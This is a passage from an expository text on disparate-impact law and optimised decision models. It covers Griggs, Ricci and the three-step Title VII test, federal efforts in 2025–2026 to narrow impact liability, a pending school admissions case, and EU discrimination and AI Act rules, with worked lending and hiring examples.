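Individual fairness requires much more than this. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes Title VII as a motive-based exception to at-will employment, the American rule that an employer may hire or dismiss people for almost any reason. An employer who rejects one of two equally good applicants for supporting a rival football team treats similar people differently, but this alone doesn't violate Title VII.

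A claim of disparate treatment is hard to prove against an optimised model because the people it harms may have no motive to point to. For example, Facebook's modified advertising tool selected mostly male audiences after its designers had removed sex from its inputs, and there is no evidence that anyone wanted that result.

### Griggs and the three-step test

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court recognised a theory of discrimination that does not require a discriminatory motive. A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test for jobs from which it had previously excluded Black workers. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate,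 but the Supreme Court ruled for the Black workers because Congress had been concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
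3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

The first step can be difficult when a model combines hundreds of features. Title VII allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis.

Suppose the lending example were about hiring, and the three score bands gave each applicant's chance of doing the job well. An employer with 800 vacancies who hired every High applicant would hire 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. The ratio of these rates is far below four-fifths, so applicants from group 2 would probably succeed at the first step. The score's accuracy in predicting performance helps the employer at the second step. At the third step, the applicants need an equally effective alternative, but none exists with this information,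 because replacing a High applicant with a Medium one means 0.3 fewer good hires on average. The employer should therefore win despite the 40-point gap in hiring rates.

New information could change that result. If a cheap work-sample test showed that 100 of group 2's Low applicants had an 80% chance of doing well, the employer would have 900 equally promising applicants for 800 jobs. Choosing among them at random would give about 533 jobs to group 1 and 267 to group 2. Expected performance would stay the same, and the gap would fall from 40 points to 27. An employer who refused to use the test could lose at the third step.

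Disparate-impact liability has never required equal selection rates as such. Title VII states that it does not require preferential treatment for any group because of a statistical imbalance, and *Griggs* rejects preference for any group, whether minority or majority.

Equal selection rates do not always protect an employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a state agency's written test for promotion. The agency then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence against a claim by Black candidates who had failed the test, because each was entitled to compete without an unjustified barrier. An auditor who compared only final selection rates would have missed the disparity in pass rates.

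### Ricci and the discarded exams

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to choose new fire captains and lieutenants. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 38% of both Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant's exam, 58% of white candidates, 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. No Black candidate ranked high enough for any of the vacancies then open. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. A group of mostly white firefighters, who had expected to be promoted, sued.

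In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held 5-4 that New Haven had treated firefighters unequally because of race when it discarded promotion exam results because white candidates had outperformed minority candidates. An employer may take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates did not provide one, since they showed only a statistical disparity, which is the first step in establishing liability. The exams were job-related, and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative with less impact.

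The Court also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. In machine learning, changing a ranking after applicants have received their scores resembles what New Haven did, while comparing several models before anyone has applied looks more like designing a test. But *Ricci* did not involve an algorithm, and it does not settle whether an employer may choose a model because of how its results differ by race.

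### The federal retreat from impact liability

Since April 2025 the federal government has tried to end or narrow impact liability in most of the fields where it applies. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), makes it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and tells agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when outcomes differ. That is hard to reconcile with the three steps, under which an employer can justify even a large difference. *Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, objects that the order misstates the law and pushes agencies to ask courts to lift existing consent decrees and injunctions.

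In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. It did so without the usual period for public comment (Willett, *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability From Title VI*). The Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments followed. In January 2026, the housing department proposed removing its own regulations on discriminatory effects (National Law Review, *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation*, 2026).

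On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise impact claims, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. PolicyRisk (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 21 July. On 7 August the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the Act, announced that it would stop bringing impact claims altogether and said it had exceeded its powers by bringing them in the past. It will still pursue lenders for disparate treatment.

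On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal guidelines on impact liability in employment are unconstitutional. The conclusion was directed at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and particularly at the 1978 employee selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines.

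| Field and statute | Main federal change | Private claims based on impact |
|---|---|---|
| Employment: Title VII | Justice Department opinion, June 2026 | Available under the statute |
| Federally funded programmes: Title VI | Justice Department rule, December 2025 | Unavailable since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) |
| Housing and home loans: Fair Housing Act | Proposed repeal of regulations, January 2026 | Available under *Inclusive Communities* (2015) |
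| Credit: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Consumer bureau rule, April 2026, and FTC statement, August 2026 | Disputed |

None of these steps repealed the three-step test in Title VII. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) stresses that the June opinion is the executive branch's legal position, not a statute or court ruling. Workers can still sue, and federal judges can reject the government's reading. Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC's *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* (2026) argues that employers must therefore keep correcting practices with an unjustified disparate impact.

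Some states are moving the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules explaining how impact claims work under the state's own discrimination law, in areas including employment, housing and lending. The rules also address automated hiring tools. The executive order directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides such state rules, so they may not last.

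Employers still have reasons to measure outcomes by group. The National Law Review points out that the agencies that dropped impact liability from their Title VI regulations can still use the same statistics to help prove intentional discrimination. It advises employers to have lawyers direct any such analysis so that the results remain confidential. Such an audit may help the employer fix a model, but applicants and researchers are unlikely to see it.

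### Whether impact liability presses employers to consider race

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who is liable for effects must watch its racial results and adjust them. It says the employer can do that only by making decisions because of race, which is disparate treatment. Since the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the Office concludes that the government may not pressure private employers into doing so either. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven faced one lawsuit if it kept the exam results and another if it discarded them.

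The technical results support part of this argument. If the law required equal selection rates when groups' scores differ, an employer that wanted the best hires would set a separate cut-off for each group, or use proxies if it could not observe group membership. Strong pressure to equalise selection rates is therefore likely to lead employers to classify applicants by group, either openly or through proxies.

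The statute does not require equal selection rates, and an employer with an accurate score has a defence. The pressure to equalise rates comes largely from the cost and uncertainty of using that defence. In the lending example, moving enough loans to satisfy the four-fifths rule would cost the lender about 140 units of profit. If the lender saw a one-in-four chance of a lawsuit that would cost 600 units even if it won, its expected loss would be 150 units, so it would lose less by moving the loans. A clearer or cheaper defence would weaken that incentive without removing the right to sue.

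The Office of Legal Counsel proposes to make the defence much easier. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that tests and similar requirements are job-related. The plaintiff would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable, the employer would win. Impact claims would serve only to expose probable intentional discrimination.

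Optimised models would easily pass this version of the second step, because an employer can nearly always say that a feature serves a purpose by helping to predict the label. But the label may be the wrong target, like the managers' past approvals in the neighbourhood example. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact should produce evidence linking the procedure to performance at work, which could expose a poorly chosen label. The Office of Legal Counsel considers these validation requirements unlawful and so burdensome that they push employers towards race-based decisions.

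A defence that is easy to meet would also protect requirements that achieve very little. Suppose a new test raised an employer's expected number of good hires from 640 to 641 but halved the number of people hired from group 2. The test would rationally serve a valid purpose, and there might be no alternative that produced the extra good hire. Under a stricter reading of business necessity, a court could ask whether such a small gain justified the reduction in hiring from group 2.

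### Removing a barrier without classifying anyone

Defenders of impact liability reply that an employer can often reduce a disparity by dropping a requirement that was never justified. Duke Power, for example, could have stopped requiring diplomas without recording anyone's race. Cara McClellan, a law professor quoted in Chalkbeat's *What a Supreme Court case about magnet school admissions could mean* (2026), makes this argument about schools. She says it is "a really radical position" to call it discrimination when schools remove barriers that fall disproportionately on underrepresented groups.

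In the neighbourhood example, for instance, if the lender trains its model on repayment instead of the managers' decisions, group 1's loans rise from 540 to 600 and group 2's from 20 to 200. The ratio of selection rates rises from 0.04 to 0.33, the lender makes more good loans, and everyone approved before is still approved.

When loans are limited, changing the rule leaves some applicants worse off. If the lender could make only 560 loans and drew lots among the High applicants, group 1 would get 420 loans on average, 120 fewer than before. The people who lost out could say that the lender had changed its rule for racial reasons, and the lender could answer that living in the North had never made them better borrowers.

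The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a truly arbitrary barrier can create liability, so it disagrees with this reply mainly about purpose. In its view, even a racially neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. The Supreme Court was more permissive in *Inclusive Communities*, where it wrote that awareness of race alone does not invalidate a housing authority's use of race-neutral tools.

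The two positions are hard to combine at the third step of the statutory test, where a court asks whether the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact. An employer that adopts such a practice to avoid liability acts partly because of the practice's effect on the racial balance, and the Office of Legal Counsel elsewhere treats acting for that reason as discrimination. In the earlier example with two models that each produced 690 repayments, the lender could face a complaint about impact if it kept the first model and a complaint about motive if it chose the second.

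One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the decision-maker would have made the change regardless of which group it helped. A lender that learns neighbourhood has no bearing on repayment has a reason to stop using it, whichever group benefits. By contrast, a disparate learning process adds points for living in the South only because this shifts loans to group 2. Both rules are group-blind, but the objection that the lender is sorting people by race is much stronger against the rule that adds points. Choosing between two equally accurate models falls between these cases, since the lender has no reason to prefer either one apart from its effect on the groups.

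### The admissions case before the Supreme Court

The U.S. Supreme Court will soon consider group-blind rules adopted for their racial effect. Its docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) shows that it agreed on 19 October to hear the case. The parents' association must file its main brief by 10 December 2026 and the school board by 19 January 2027.

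The dispute concerns selective "magnet" programmes at middle schools in Maryland. The district changed its admissions criteria in 2017 and again during the pandemic, and now combines test scores, grades and a lottery. The association, made up mostly of Asian American parents, argues that officials acted because Asian American students held nearly half the places. According to Chalkbeat, court filings show that these students' share then fell at two of the schools and rose at the other two.

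The Court limited the case to whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must prove an "aggregate disparate impact" on their group, relative to its share of the applicants. The case is therefore about how to prove intentional discrimination and does not directly concern whether impact liability under Title VII is valid.

*Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?* (Walsh, 2026) describes a split among four federal appeals courts. A parents' association says that in the First and Fourth Circuits, a challenge to an admissions policy fails unless the policy pushed the affected group's enrolment below its share of applicants. The Second Circuit rejected that requirement in a 2024 case about New York. The Third Circuit also rejected it in a 2026 case about Philadelphia, and held that courts could also consider the effect on individual students.

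The lending example shows that the outcome of a legal challenge can depend on the benchmark. Group 1 makes up half the applicants. It gets 600 of 800 loans under a single cut-off, and 371 of 742 under the group-blind rule designed for parity. If a public university switched from the first rule to the second, group 1 would lose 229 places but still hold exactly half of them. A challenge would fail at the outset in the First and Fourth Circuits, because group 1's share of places would not be below its share of applicants. That happens only when a group's selection rate is below the overall rate. In the Second and Third Circuits, the rejected applicants could go on to argue that the university had changed its rule because of race.

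### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. The directive covers employment and services such as loans. Other directives cover sex and, in employment only, age, religion, disability and sexual orientation.

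Direct discrimination doesn't require proof of intent to harm a group, and it can include the use of some proxies. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. An employer usually cannot defend direct discrimination by showing that it serves the business, although the law allows some exceptions, particularly for age. Accurate statistics do not necessarily justify it either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court ended different insurance premiums for men and women.

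For most optimised models, where the proxies are imperfect, indirect discrimination is the more natural claim. The law on indirect discrimination doesn't require equal selection rates, and a lender can defend an accurate score as a means of avoiding defaults. But in Europe, once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove that its practice is necessary, which includes showing that less harmful means would not achieve the same aim. In the United States, the person suing has to identify the less harmful alternative. A European lender therefore has more reason to search for a less discriminatory model before anyone complains.

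European law allows some positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but it limits preferential treatment of individuals. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified candidates of the other sex. The parity rule that approves all of group 2's Medium applicants while refusing some of group 1's High applicants is similar, so it would probably be hard to defend in hiring.

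Anyone who tests for racial bias also needs data on race, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. These developers may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

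These conditions allow a developer to use A to measure selection rates or error rates, and perhaps to train a less biased model. They do not authorise a lender to apply separate cut-offs by race to loan decisions. The ban on sharing the data may also make it harder to hire an outside auditor. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. This would help a bank that wants to test a model it bought from another company on its own applicants.
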